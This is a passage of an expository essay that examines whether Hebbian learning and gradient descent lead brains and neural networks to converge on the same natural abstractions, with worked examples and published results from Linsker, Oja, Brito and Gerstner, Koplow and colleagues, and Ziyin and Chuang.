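The later posts seem never to have come out. Nellessen's newsletter, *Denkwiese*, has entries up to August 2025 but only two posts from the series, dated 21 November and 25 December 2022. Kirchner's newsletter, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, has only the introduction, and its entries stop in January 2023. The next post was also supposed to present the evidence from neuroscience, so that is missing too.

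But Linsker had already worked out the link between variance and information in the 1980s. In *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, he proposed that each layer of a sensory system develops so that its output carries as much information as possible about its input, given the noise in the system and limits such as the range of its connections. In *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, he then derived what this principle implies for linear neurons whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

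In the simplest version, the neuron's output includes noise with variance B. If V is the variance of the output before the noise, a single neuron conveys ½ log₂(1 + V/B) bits about its inputs. The weights affect this number only through V. So among weights of a given length, those that produce the greatest variance also let the neuron convey the most information, and they lie along the first principal component. In the two-input example with B = 1, a neuron that adds its inputs has V = 3 and conveys 1 bit. A neuron connected to only one input conveys 0.79 bits, and one that takes the difference between the inputs conveys 0.5.

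The length has to be fixed because a neuron could otherwise make the noise negligible just by increasing its weights. Linsker called this constraint arbitrary and found a way to do without it. If equal, independent noise enters on every input line instead, larger weights amplify the noise as much as the signal, and the same direction is best at any length.

The principal component is also the best choice for a second reason, which doesn't depend on noise. Linsker noted that estimates of all the inputs from the output of one linear neuron have the smallest average error when the neuron computes the first principal component. In the example, the inputs have a total variance of 4. Knowing their sum leaves a variance of 1 unexplained, while knowing only the first input leaves 1.5.

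When the noise is unequal, maximizing variance no longer maximizes information. In another of Linsker's models, longer connections are noisier than shorter ones. The most informative weights then form a central peak of excitation with shallow inhibition on either side, similar to the receptive fields of cells in the eye. Linsker's general point was that the significant features of the input are those with the largest variance relative to the variance that noise causes.

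The link therefore exists, under conditions that a brain may or may not meet. But it concerns information about the neuron's own inputs, including details found in only one of them. A natural latent contains only what different parts of the world have in common, so a neuron could summarize its inputs very well while capturing little of what they share.

### Is a principal component a natural abstraction?

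Some small examples show when the two coincide. They are not from the sequence or the work of Oja and Linsker, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

Suppose three inputs measure the greenness of three patches of a leaf. Each is the sum of a shared cause, the leaf's overall greenness, with a variance of 1, and independent noise from local blemishes, also with a variance of 1. Every input then has a variance of 2 and every pair has a covariance of 1, so the first principal component weights the inputs equally, and the neuron averages them. The average has a variance of 1 from the shared cause and 1/3 from the noise. Its squared correlation with the cause, which is the share of the cause's variance that a linear prediction from the average explains, is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a single input.

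With 100 patches, the figure rises to 0.99. The leaf's greenness is then close to a natural latent, because the patches are independent given the greenness and half of them are enough to estimate it well. A Hebbian neuron would find it without supervision. Oja gave a similar example, where each input is the same fixed pattern plus equal noise on every line, and the neuron's weights become a copy of the pattern.

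If we go back to three patches and raise the noise variance of the third input to 100, as a flickering lamp over that patch might, that input has by far the largest variance. The first principal component gives it a weight of about 1 and the others about 0.01 each, so the neuron's output mostly tracks the lamp. Its squared correlation with the leaf's greenness falls to about 0.01. Weighting each input by the inverse of its noise variance, in the proportions 1, 1 and 0.01, would raise this to about 0.67.

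The inputs share the same cause in both cases, and they are still independent of one another given that cause. Only the size of one input's private noise has changed. The *second* principal component has a squared correlation of about 0.66 with the greenness, so a network that extracted several components would keep the information. But the learning rule would not identify the second component as a property of the leaf and the first as a fault in the lighting.

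A change of units can cause a similar problem. If we return to equal noise and multiply the third input by 10, as in a conversion from centimetres to millimetres, the inputs still contain the same information. But the first principal component now follows the third input, and its squared correlation with the shared cause drops from 0.75 to about 0.5. Natural latents are unaffected because they are defined by information in bits, which a change of units doesn't alter.

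A defender of the sequence could answer that brains don't face an arbitrary choice of units, because a neuron's firing rate lies between zero and some maximum. Linsker built this limit into his fourth model by scaling the output of every neuron to the same variance. If the layer below did this, converting centimetres to millimetres would make no difference, and the squared correlation for the neuron under the flickering lamp would go back up to about 0.66. This answers both examples well, but Nellessen and Kirchner's derivation doesn't include such a step.

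Rescaling doesn't help with repeated inputs, however. Suppose a hundred inputs carry the same measurement of one patch, blemishes included, a single input carries a measurement of another patch, and all of them have the same variance. The first principal component follows the hundred copies and reaches a squared correlation of about 0.5 with the leaf's greenness, whereas weighting the two measurements equally would reach 0.67. Wentworth's abstractions are useful for predicting things far away, but a principal component weights variation repeated across a hundred neighbouring inputs as heavily as variation shared by a hundred distant ones.

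Some natural latents don't show up in the covariance. For example, suppose two distant spots on a lawn are each lighter or darker than average at random. Both differ from the average by the same amount, the contrast, which is large in harsh sunlight and small under cloud. The contrast is an exact natural latent, because you can work it out from either spot, and once you know it, the two spots are independent. But the covariance of the spots is zero, because when one is light, the other is as likely to be dark as light. Every direction then has the same variance, so the condition of Oja's theorem fails, and no choice of weights gives an output that correlates with the contrast. Extracting the contrast requires a non-linear step, such as ignoring the sign. Many Hebbian networks have a non-linear step, but this derivation leaves it out.

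*Local Synaptic Learning Rules Suffice to Maximize Mutual Information* (Linsker, 1992) later gave a local rule that handles unequal noise. It describes a linear network that alternates between two phases. In the learning phase, the network receives signal and noise together, and a Hebbian rule changes its feedforward connections. In the unlearning phase, it receives only noise, and the opposite rule weakens connections between neurons that are active together. Together, the two phases follow the gradient of the information instead of the variance. A neuron trained this way under the flickering lamp should learn to discount it, if the lamp keeps flickering when the leaf is out of sight. But the method requires periods of pure noise, and its result depends on what counts as noise, which is close to the question of which features of the world matter.

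Finally, the covariance matrix describes a neuron's inputs, which depend on the brain's wiring as well as the world. Linsker described a layered network that received only random, uncorrelated activity. Its early cells compared the centre of a small region with the surroundings, and because neighbouring cells drew on overlapping regions, their outputs were correlated. Given these correlated inputs, a Hebbian rule made cells in a later layer respond to edges at a particular angle, much like cells in the visual cortex. Macaques have such cells at birth, before they have seen any edges. Evolution may have favoured this wiring because the world is full of edges, but in that case the abstraction came from natural selection, and Hebbian learning only helped to build it.

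## Hebbian networks trained on images

Nellessen and Kirchner's derivation implies that a linear Hebbian neuron trained on small patches of photographs should learn their first principal component. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so the patches vary most in broad gradations from light to dark, and the first principal component is a gradation that covers the whole patch. By contrast, each edge-detecting cell in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, responds to only a small part of the visual field.

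Neuroscientists call the pattern that drives a neuron most strongly its receptive field. Brito and Gerstner (2016) showed in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* that Hebbian neurons can develop receptive fields like those in the cortex if the learning rule includes a nonlinear step.

### Why a non-linear rule finds edges

In their rule, the change in each weight depends on a function f of the neuron's total input u:

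change in wᵢ is proportional to xᵢ f(u), where u = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

After each step, they rescale the weights to a length of 1. The function f combines how strongly the neuron fires at a given u with how much its connections change at a given firing rate. If f(u) = u, this is the plain Hebbian rule, and the weights move toward the direction with the highest average u², which is the first principal component. If f(u) = u³, the weights move toward a direction with a high average u⁴, which depends much more on rare, extreme values than average u² does.

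For example, suppose a neuron has two independent inputs, both with a variance of 1. Input A is always 1 or −1. Input B is 0 nine times out of ten, and otherwise about 3.16 or −3.16. The average of u² is 1 whether the neuron responds only to A or only to B, so the linear rule doesn't move the weights toward either. But the average of u⁴ is 1 for A and 10 for B, so the cubic rule moves the weights toward B, while a rule with f(u) = −u³ moves them toward A.

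Edges in photographs are like input B. A filter for an edge at one place and angle barely responds to most patches, but responds strongly to the few that contain the edge. A filter with random weights adds up many unrelated pixels, so its outputs follow a distribution closer to a bell curve.

To isolate this effect, Brito and Gerstner whitened a million patches of 16 by 16 pixels, transforming the pixels so that every direction had the same variance. This left no feature for a linear rule to learn. They tried ten functions f, along with the negative of each. Seven of the ten produced small, oriented edge detectors, and the negatives of those seven produced random patterns. Of the other three, the linear function produced no feature, and two symmetric functions produced localized receptive fields with no preferred angle.

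Some of the functions come from engineering methods such as sparse coding, which represents each image with as few active neurons as possible. Another came from combining a realistic model of a cortical neuron with a plasticity rule that earlier researchers had fitted to measurements from the visual cortex. Even Oja's rule can find edges if the neuron fires only above a threshold, because the rule's link to principal components holds only for linear neurons.

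Brito and Gerstner also trained networks of 50 and 1,000 neurons that inhibited one another, and the edge detectors spread out over different positions, angles and lengths. Neurons trained on recordings of speech developed receptive fields localized in time and frequency. When the simulated left and right eyes saw different parts of a scene, as with a squint, a neuron came to respond to only one eye, which also happens in animals.

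### What the edges show about convergence

This is good evidence for convergence on early features. Many learning rules produce edge detectors because edges stand out statistically in the images. The features also resemble those in the human visual cortex.

For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence that the brain uses any particular rule. Brito and Gerstner conclude that receptive fields can't settle which model of learning is right. Some resemblance to the visual cortex may not require learning at all. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment* (2026) compares human brain scans with the same network trained under four learning rules and left untrained. At high resolution, the untrained network matched the primary visual cortex better than the one trained by backpropagation, which carries errors back through the layers for gradient descent.

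The results also depend on how thoroughly the images are whitened. When Brito and Gerstner whitened the images only approximately, small networks went back to learning broad patterns like principal components. A network of 1,000 neurons still developed some smaller receptive fields, because competition forced its neurons to learn different patterns. The early visual pathway removes some of the correlation between neurons, but probably not all of it.

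The same researchers later found a rule that needs no whitening. In *Learning what matters*, De Brito and Gerstner (2024) simulated a neuron with three groups of 20 inputs. One group shared a signal with rare, large values, another shared a bell-curve signal with a standard deviation 1.2 times as large, and the third carried independent background noise. Under Oja's rule, the neuron learned the bell-curve signal because it had more variance. The same happened under a non-linear rule with Oja's style of decay. The neuron learned the signal with rare, large values once the researchers replaced the decay with a second Hebbian term of opposite sign, whose strength tracks the neuron's average squared output.

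This rule doesn't depend on the choice of units, so it avoids one of the problems with the original derivation. It would also ignore a flickering lamp if the flicker followed a bell curve and the leaf's greenness didn't. But it assumes that the features worth learning are the ones with rare, extreme values. A natural latent can also follow a bell curve, in which case the rule cannot single it out.

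None of these simulated neurons learns a concept like "tree". Each responds to a weighted sum of 256 pixels, and no set of weights gives a high total for every tree and a low one for everything else. Moving a trunk a few pixels to the left can change the response completely. Brito and Gerstner also fed a neuron the outputs of simulated cells that already tolerated small shifts in an edge, and the neuron learned to respond to one orientation across neighbouring positions. But they built that tolerance into the cells by hand, and a network would have to learn far more of it to represent a concept like "tree".

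### Adding a predictive term

Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, tried to get that tolerance from time. When you walk around a dog, the image on your retina keeps changing, but for several seconds it is still the same dog. Their rule therefore encourages a neuron to give similar outputs to images that occur close together. For a neuron with output z, it is:

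change in wⱼ is proportional to xⱼ f′(a) × [−(change in z) + λ(z − z̄)/σ²]

Here xⱼ is the input, f′(a) is the slope of the neuron's response at its current total input a, z̄ is its recent average output, σ² is the variance of that output, and λ sets the balance between the two terms in brackets:

- The predictive term, −(change in z), opposes any change in output since the previous image.
- The Hebbian term, λ(z − z̄)/σ², pushes the output further from its average. Dividing by the variance makes the push weaker when the output already varies a lot, which prevents runaway growth.

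For example, suppose f′(a), λ, σ² and the average output are all 1. If the output rises from 2 to 2.5, the terms are −0.5 and +1.5, so connections from active inputs grow stronger. If it jumps from 0 to 2.5, the terms are −2.5 and +1.5, so those connections weaken.

Halvagal and Zenke first tested the rule on a neuron with two inputs. One input indicated which of two clusters a data point came from, and it seldom changed from one point to the next. The other was fresh noise each time. With Oja's rule, the neuron came to respond to the noise once the noise had as much variance as the difference between clusters. With the full rule, it kept responding to the cluster, because the predictive term favors inputs that stay steady over time, as in the earlier example of the green leaf under a flickering lamp.

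They then trained a deep convolutional network, in which each neuron receives input from a small region and the same weights apply at every position. Each layer learned separately, with no error signal passing between layers. They also added a third term to reduce duplication among neurons in the same layer. The images came from STL-10 and CIFAR-10, which contain photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. Instead of video, they trained the network on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, made with random crops, blurring, colour changes and mirror reversals.

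To measure what the network had learned, they froze it and trained a simple linear classifier to name the category from its output. The results on STL-10 were:

| Version of the rule | Accuracy | What happened in the network |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 63.2% | Accuracy rose over the first six layers, then levelled off |
| Without the predictive term | 27.0% | Accuracy rose in early layers, then fell |
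| Without the Hebbian term | Below 31.6% | Activity collapsed to zero |
| Without the third term | Below 31.6% | The neurons nearly all carried the same signal |
| No network, only raw pixels | 31.6% | |

On CIFAR-10, the full rule reached 59.4%, compared with 35.9% for raw pixels. Training the whole network by backpropagation on the same objective raised the figures to 72.5% on STL-10 and 70.4% on CIFAR-10.

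In this network, the Hebbian term alone did not produce invariant representations of objects. The rise and fall without the predictive term fits Brito and Gerstner's results, because Hebbian learning helped only in the early layers. Breaking the link between the paired images had the same effect as removing the predictive term.

The predictive term is also closer than the Hebbian one to what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent. It favours whatever two views have in common, while the Hebbian term mainly prevents the trivial solution of a constant output. But Halvagal and Zenke chose which alterations left an image "the same", so some of the invariance came from their choices. Their second test is more convincing on this point. They trained networks on artificial videos of simple shapes whose size, colour or viewing angle changed gradually, and the networks separated the shapes only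 when the predictive term was present.

There is some evidence that monkeys learn in a similar way. While a macaque moved its eyes toward an object, Li and DiCarlo swapped the object for another. After many swaps, neurons that had preferred the first object lost or reversed their preference, but only at the location of the swaps. Halvagal and Zenke's network reproduced this pattern qualitatively.

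### Can Hebbian learning manage alone?

Other purely Hebbian networks may still work even though one Hebbian term failed. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained networks with SoftHebb, a method that uses no predictive term or error signal. The neurons in a layer compete, so the most active one makes a Hebbian change while the others make smaller changes in the opposite direction. With a linear classifier on top, SoftHebb reached 76.2% accuracy on STL-10 and 80.3% on CIFAR-10.

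Much of this success depends on the network's design. Convolution and merging neighbouring positions make the network tolerant to shifts without any learning, and each layer has four times as many channels (sets of shared weights) as the one before. A SoftHebb network with one fully connected layer reached only 43.9% on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier can also succeed with features that are only partly invariant. Still, these results show that, with competition, Hebbian networks can learn features much more complex than edges.

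*Local minimization of prediction errors drives learning of invariant object representations* describes another network with purely Hebbian weight changes. It learned stable representations of objects, but it is wired for prediction, with neurons that compute the mismatch between predictions from higher layers and activity in lower ones.

### The gap to gradient descent

*Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SoftHebb with backpropagation in the same network. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu, 2026) combined several local learning rules and compared the result with a conventional network of the same size. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and ImageNet has 1,000.

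| Method | Images | Local rule | Backpropagation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 87.0% | 6.6 |
| Fatan Serj and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 85.8% | 5.7 |
| SoftHebb | CIFAR-100 | 55.9% | 63.6% | 7.6 |
| Fatan Serj and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 47.6% | 55.1% | 7.5 |
| SoftHebb | ImageNet | 26.1% | 58.8% | 32.8 |

The gaps on small images are modest, but they come from small networks. Journé and colleagues list a 152-layer network trained with backpropagation that had reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 by 2020. Much of a local method's accuracy may also come from parts that don't learn. Fatan Serj and colleagues' system begins with fixed filters for edges and colours, and reached 61.4% on CIFAR-10 before any learning. Hebbian learning without their additional rules raised that to 71.0%.

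Hua and colleagues reached 73.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, compared with 76.0% for backpropagation. But their method takes only the size of each weight change from a Hebbian rule. The direction, up or down, comes from the backpropagated gradient, so the method isn't local. The Hebbian part does contribute, since the accuracy of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.7% to 63.2% when they used only the direction and made every change the same size.

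More surprisingly, *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) reports that a network with a local Hebbian rule outperformed an ordinary network with the same number of hidden units on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. Unlike a plain Hebbian network, however, this one pairs its bottom-up connections with symmetric top-down ones, which can carry information from later layers back to earlier ones.

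Learning one layer at a time may not be the main obstacle. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained each layer by gradient descent on its own objective, which rewards agreement between two altered copies of an image. In one run on CIFAR-10, their widest four-layer network reached a best accuracy of 78.3% this way, compared with 77.4% when all the layers were trained together. In eight-layer networks, joint training kept a small lead at its best point. These layers had a good objective and no Hebbian rule, which suggests that a layer's objective matters at least as much as whether its learning is local.

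### How Hebbian is the brain?

According to *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, Hebbian learning is still the standard framework for how brains form associations, but it requires two neurons to fire within milliseconds of each other, while behaviour unfolds over seconds. The evidence for lasting changes comes mainly from slices of brain tissue stimulated in precisely repeated patterns, and *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* notes that it may not carry over to the irregular activity of a living brain. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, neurons also change in a way that *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity* (Jain, Nakahata and colleagues, 2024) calls non-Hebbian. A long electrical event in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, strengthens connections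 that were active within several seconds of it, sometimes after a single experience. The change depends on when the input arrives relative to this event. According to *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, the relative timing of the two neurons' firing doesn't matter. Nobody knows how common this process is outside the hippocampus.

Dendrites in the cortex can also change separately from one another. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound and found that responses to it grew in the outermost dendrites of neurons in the auditory cortex but not in those near the cell body. A rule that uses only the neuron's overall output can't fully describe this. Hua and colleagues point out that chemical signals such as dopamine, which reach many neurons at once, can determine whether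 a Hebbian change happens and can reverse its direction. Some of these signals reflect reward, so the features a brain learns depend partly on what has mattered to the animal, as well as on the statistics of its surroundings. Two animals in the same surroundings could therefore learn different features.

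## Networks trained by gradient descent that look Hebbian

Nellessen and Kirchner's argument still needs to connect Hebbian brains to AI systems trained by gradient descent. The connection may be that gradient descent ends up making roughly Hebbian changes to the weights. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2026) found in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* that it often does, and they explained why. But their explanation applies just as well to a network that learns nothing, which is a problem for this connection.

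Their measure, Hebbian alignment, compares the directions of two weight changes at a given training step. One is the change that comes from the error alone, leaving out weight decay, and the other is the change a Hebbian rule would make. The score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A negative score is called anti-Hebbian.

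### Why weight decay makes learning look Hebbian

Take one layer with inputs a, weights W and outputs b = Wa, before any non-linear step. Each training step changes the weights by g − γW, where g is the learning signal and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the weight decay. The derivation is short:

1. Near the end of training, the weights no longer change on average. The average learning signal must therefore cancel the decay, so it equals γW.
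2. The Hebbian change to the weight wᵢⱼ is bᵢaⱼ. To compare it with the average learning signal, multiply it by γwᵢⱼ and add up the results for all the weights.
3. For each output neuron i, the sum of wᵢⱼaⱼ over the inputs is just bᵢ. The total is therefore γ times the sum of the squared outputs.
4. Averaged over many inputs, this is γ times the layer's mean squared activity, which is positive unless the layer is silent.

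For example, suppose a neuron has one input, which is 1 or −1, and should output twice that input. Without decay, gradient descent on half the squared error brings the weight to 2, and the learning signal disappears. With a decay rate of γ = 0.25, the weight settles at 1.6. The output is then too small in magnitude, so the learning signal pushes the weight up by 0.4, while decay pulls it down by 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. A Hebbian rule would also push the weight up, by 1.6. The product of the two upward pushes is 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, which equals γ times the squared output, 0.25 × 2.56.

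As in the earlier tree example, gradient descent makes the Hebbian change because the neuron's output is too low. Weight decay keeps outputs slightly too low permanently.

The four steps apply whether g is a gradient or any other signal that keeps the weights from shrinking to zero. Koplow and colleagues also derive a stronger result for gradient descent. If the total strength of the layer's input is about the same for every example, the learning signal and the Hebbian change are correlated across examples.

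At perfect balance, the cosine doesn't depend on γ, because changing γ changes only the length of the average learning signal. Stronger decay still raises the alignment because real training never balances perfectly. If A is the cosine at perfect balance and q is the remaining imbalance divided by the size of the decay term, the alignment of the average signal is at least (A − q)/(1 + q). With A = 0.8 and q = 0.2, this lower bound is 0.5. If the decay were a tenth as strong and the imbalance the same, q would be 2 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

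### How noise reverses the sign

Now we add random noise with variance σ² to the weight before each step. In the example, noise that raises the weight by ε lowers the learning signal from 0.4 to 0.4 − ε and raises the Hebbian change from 1.6 to 1.6 + ε. Their product is 0.64 − 1.2ε − ε², which averages 0.64 − σ². If σ is above 0.8, the average is negative and the learning signal looks anti-Hebbian.

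The decay contributes an amount roughly proportional to γ and the noise an amount proportional to σ², so the boundary between the two regimes lies where γ is proportional to σ². If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, offsetting it takes about four times as much decay. The noise reverses the step-by-step correlation but doesn't change the average learning signal, which in this example is still 0.4 and points in the Hebbian direction.

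Koplow and colleagues found a boundary of this shape when they trained a small regression network with different amounts of noise and decay. They had trouble reproducing the effect in classification tasks or outside the last few layers of much larger networks.

### What happened in the experiments

Most of the experiments used small networks with two layers of 128 neurons. Some of these networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Others learned to imitate a "teacher", a network of the same design with different random weights, from 20,000 random inputs. A third group of experiments trained a small transformer on the teacher task.

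In the teacher tasks, the researchers tried four learning signals. The first was ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. The second was Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. The third was direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to each layer through fixed random connections. The fourth was random, so the network could learn nothing from it. The table gives the Hebbian alignment at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

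| Network | Learning signal | No decay | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression network | SGD | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Regression network | Adam | −0.02 | 0.66 | Weights collapsed to zero |
| Regression network | Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Regression network | Random | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | SGD | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | Adam | −0.02 | 0.99 | Weights collapsed to zero |
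| Transformer | Direct feedback alignment | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Transformer | Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Alignment rose with weight decay in every row, though by very different amounts. Weight decay can't be the only cause of alignment, since direct feedback alignment scored 0.45 in the regression network without it.

The random signal came from a fixed random network that turned each batch of inputs into a random pattern of weight changes. Another rule added or subtracted that pattern, whichever brought the overall size of the weights closer to a target. Without decay, the weights reached the target size, the updates that grew them and the updates that shrank them cancelled out, and alignment was zero. Decay pulled the weights below the target, so the signal had to grow them more often than shrink them, and alignment rose to 0.50 in the regression network.

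On CIFAR-10, alignment rose with weight decay for four different activation functions (the non-linear step in each neuron). It also rose in the second layer of networks with up to 50 million parameters, and alignment appeared long before the networks stopped learning. But when Koplow and colleagues tried larger networks and other training methods, some or all of the layers were often strongly anti-Hebbian, even with strong weight decay. They suspect that these layers never came close enough to balance, but they have no theory of when this happens. All of their networks were far smaller than current language models.

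High alignment was not a sign of good learning either. In the regression experiments with noise, the networks that did best on new examples had alignment near zero. This may be only because noise and decay both made it harder to match the teacher, and alignment is near zero when both are small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also peaked between the Hebbian and anti-Hebbian regimes when the researchers varied the batch size or the learning rate along with the decay.

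The resemblance also did not hold in reverse. The same kind of network, trained on CIFAR-10 with Oja's rule, performed poorly, and by the end of training its weight changes had no consistent relation to those gradient descent would have made.

### What the likeness is evidence of

If almost any learning rule looks Hebbian once weight decay is added, then looking Hebbian is no evidence that brains and AI networks learn the same concepts. Even a network driven by a random signal can look Hebbian, and such a network learns no concepts.

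Hebbian alignment compares a network's learning signal with its own current weights, so it can't show whether those weights resemble anything in a brain. The average Hebbian change equals W multiplied by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, this product is W itself. The average learning signal at balance is γW, so in that case its alignment with the Hebbian change is exactly 1 whatever the weights are, even for a layer of meaningless patterns instead of edge detectors.

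The result also weakens the first step of the argument, that brains learn largely by Hebbian rules. Neuroscientists often treat Hebbian changes at synapses as evidence that the brain doesn't learn by gradient descent. Koplow and colleagues point out that the learning signal is probably a fast electrical process, while decay is a slow biochemical one, such as the shrinking of the small spines on which synapses sit. Experimenters could therefore measure the learning signal without the decay, and they would see Hebbian changes even if the underlying rule were something else. Koplow and colleagues add that genuinely Hebbian processes almost certainly occur in the brain too.

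### Different rules, same solution

A better way to connect Hebbian learning and gradient descent would be to compare the features they end up with. The two rules could change the weights quite differently during training and still learn the same features.

The clearest case is the linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) found every point where gradient descent on such a network could stop. The error is lowest when a hidden layer of p neurons captures the first p principal components of the data. Every other stopping point is a saddle, where some small change in the weights still lowers the error, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse local minimum. It can still slow down, because saddles with lower error have fewer directions that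 reduce the error further, as Baldi noted in related work.

With the two correlated inputs from the earlier example and a single hidden neuron, the error is 1 if the neuron adds the inputs and 3 if it takes their difference. Tilting the weights slightly from the difference toward the sum reduces the error, so gradient descent arrives at the sum, as Oja's rule does. Baldi and Hornik observed that for a single linear neuron the two methods have the same solution, up to a scaling of the weights.

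They left open whether this would hold for several Hebbian neurons learning together. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, soon gave a Hebbian rule for which it nearly does. Each neuron subtracts from the inputs what it and the neurons before it already account for, then makes a Hebbian change based on the remainder. Sanger proved that, starting from random weights, the first neuron converges to the first principal component, the second neuron to the second, and so on.

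The match is not quite complete, because gradient descent finds only the subspace that the principal components span. Each hidden neuron of the autoencoder may carry a different mixture of the components, as long as the output layer can undo the mixing. Baldi and Hornik expected the mixtures to look random, and thought this was why earlier researchers hadn't noticed the connection with principal components. Such mixtures are also the problem that Jenner and colleagues raised about convergence.

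Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that weight decay rules out all mixtures of the principal components except rotations and reflections. A standard factorization of the trained weights then recovers the components. Individual neurons may still carry mixtures, but rotations and reflections preserve the distance between any two items, so items that are similar in one such network are similar in all of them.

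This result connects Hebbian learning to gradient descent, but only for linear networks that reconstruct their inputs. These networks also share the faults of principal components. In the example of the leaf under the flickering lamp, an autoencoder with one hidden neuron would track the lamp's flicker, just as a Hebbian neuron does.

Baldi and Hornik also showed that when a linear network is trained to predict something other than its input, its hidden layer instead captures the leading components of the best linear predictions of the target. If the target is the leaf's greenness, the network learns to discount the lamp. So gradient descent reaches the Hebbian solution when its objective is to reconstruct the input, but most of today's AI systems have other objectives.

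### The same function without the same representation

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) showed that two networks can produce identical outputs and still represent things differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe derived formulas for all the weights with which a two-layer linear network can solve a given task perfectly, and found that the hidden representation could be almost anything. For one task, they chose weights that arranged the items in the hidden layer into the shape of an elephant. They then altered the weights of a non-linear network that classified handwritten digits until its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its classifications of the training images.

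Wentworth had worried about scrambled networks like these, but suspected that selection would favour solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights or the data. Braun and colleagues showed mathematically that robustness to noise in the weights determines the hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. Robustness to noise in the inputs and low error on new data do not restrict it much.

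A two-layer network with one weight in each layer shows why. If the two weights must multiply to 1, they could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Adding small independent noise of variance s to each weight produces an average squared error of about 2s in the first case and about 100s in the second, because the large weight amplifies the noise in the small one. In larger networks, weight noise similarly penalizes any scrambling that needs large activity or large weights to undo.

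So there is a plausible reason, unrelated to Hebbian learning, for networks with the same task to share a representation. But the analysis shows only which solutions are robust, not whether training finds them.

### A proof of perfect convergence

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, describe an idealized case in which it does. The theorem first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), and the later paper explains the proof step by step.

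The theorem concerns two stacks of linear layers, which may differ in width and depth. Each stack sits between fixed linear transformations that stand in for the rest of a larger network. The two networks receive different views of the same data, related by an invertible linear transformation, and learn to predict the same labels. According to the theorem, after training by SGD, every layer of one network is perfectly aligned with every layer of the other, meaning that the similarity between any two items is the same in both layers, apart from a constant factor.

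Most of the weights that minimize the error don't have this property, because applying any invertible mixing to one layer's output and undoing it in the next leaves the error unchanged. The noise in SGD selects the weights that do. To a first approximation, training with finite steps on small batches adds a penalty on the squared size of the gradients for individual examples. Those gradients don't disappear at the lowest error, because the labels contain random noise that no network can predict. Ziyin and Chuang find that, at the minimum-error weights with the smallest penalty, the hidden representation no longer depends on which view of the data the network received.

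For example, suppose the labels are noisy copies of two independent features, and the second network receives the second feature in millimetres instead of centimetres. If we work through their equations for a two-layer network, we find that the SGD penalty makes both features equally prominent in the hidden layer, whatever the units, so the first layer undoes the conversion. A principal component would change completely, as it did in the earlier example with the same conversion.

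The proof relies on strong assumptions. The networks are linear, they reach the best possible solution, and their remaining errors are independent of the input, which would rarely be true of a real task. Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the result:

- Weight decay replaces the SGD penalty with one on the size of the weights, which does depend on units. With decay alone, the feature in millimetres would be about 3.2 times as prominent in the second network's hidden layer as the other feature.
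- Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps without random batches, preserves certain relations between the initial weights of neighbouring layers. Networks that start differently therefore end differently.
- If one network learns from a transformed version of the other's labels, the representations differ.
- A network that gets stuck at a saddle can't fully match one that reaches the minimum.
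- Each network's data may contain features that the other's lack. If the labels depend on those features, the networks will represent different things.
- The shared solution may lie where the error curves so steeply that training with finite steps can't settle there.

Weight decay makes the learning signal look Hebbian, but in this model it also prevents perfect convergence. This doesn't contradict the result of Kunin and colleagues, because their autoencoders all receive the same data in the same units. When networks receive different views of the data, decay makes each network's representation depend partly on its view.

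The item about labels matters more for the comparison with humans. An AI system and a brain may observe the same world, but they learn to predict different things about it. The theorem covers differences in what networks observe but not in what they are trained to predict. Ziyin and Chuang found this asymmetry surprising, and say nobody has yet confirmed it by experiment.

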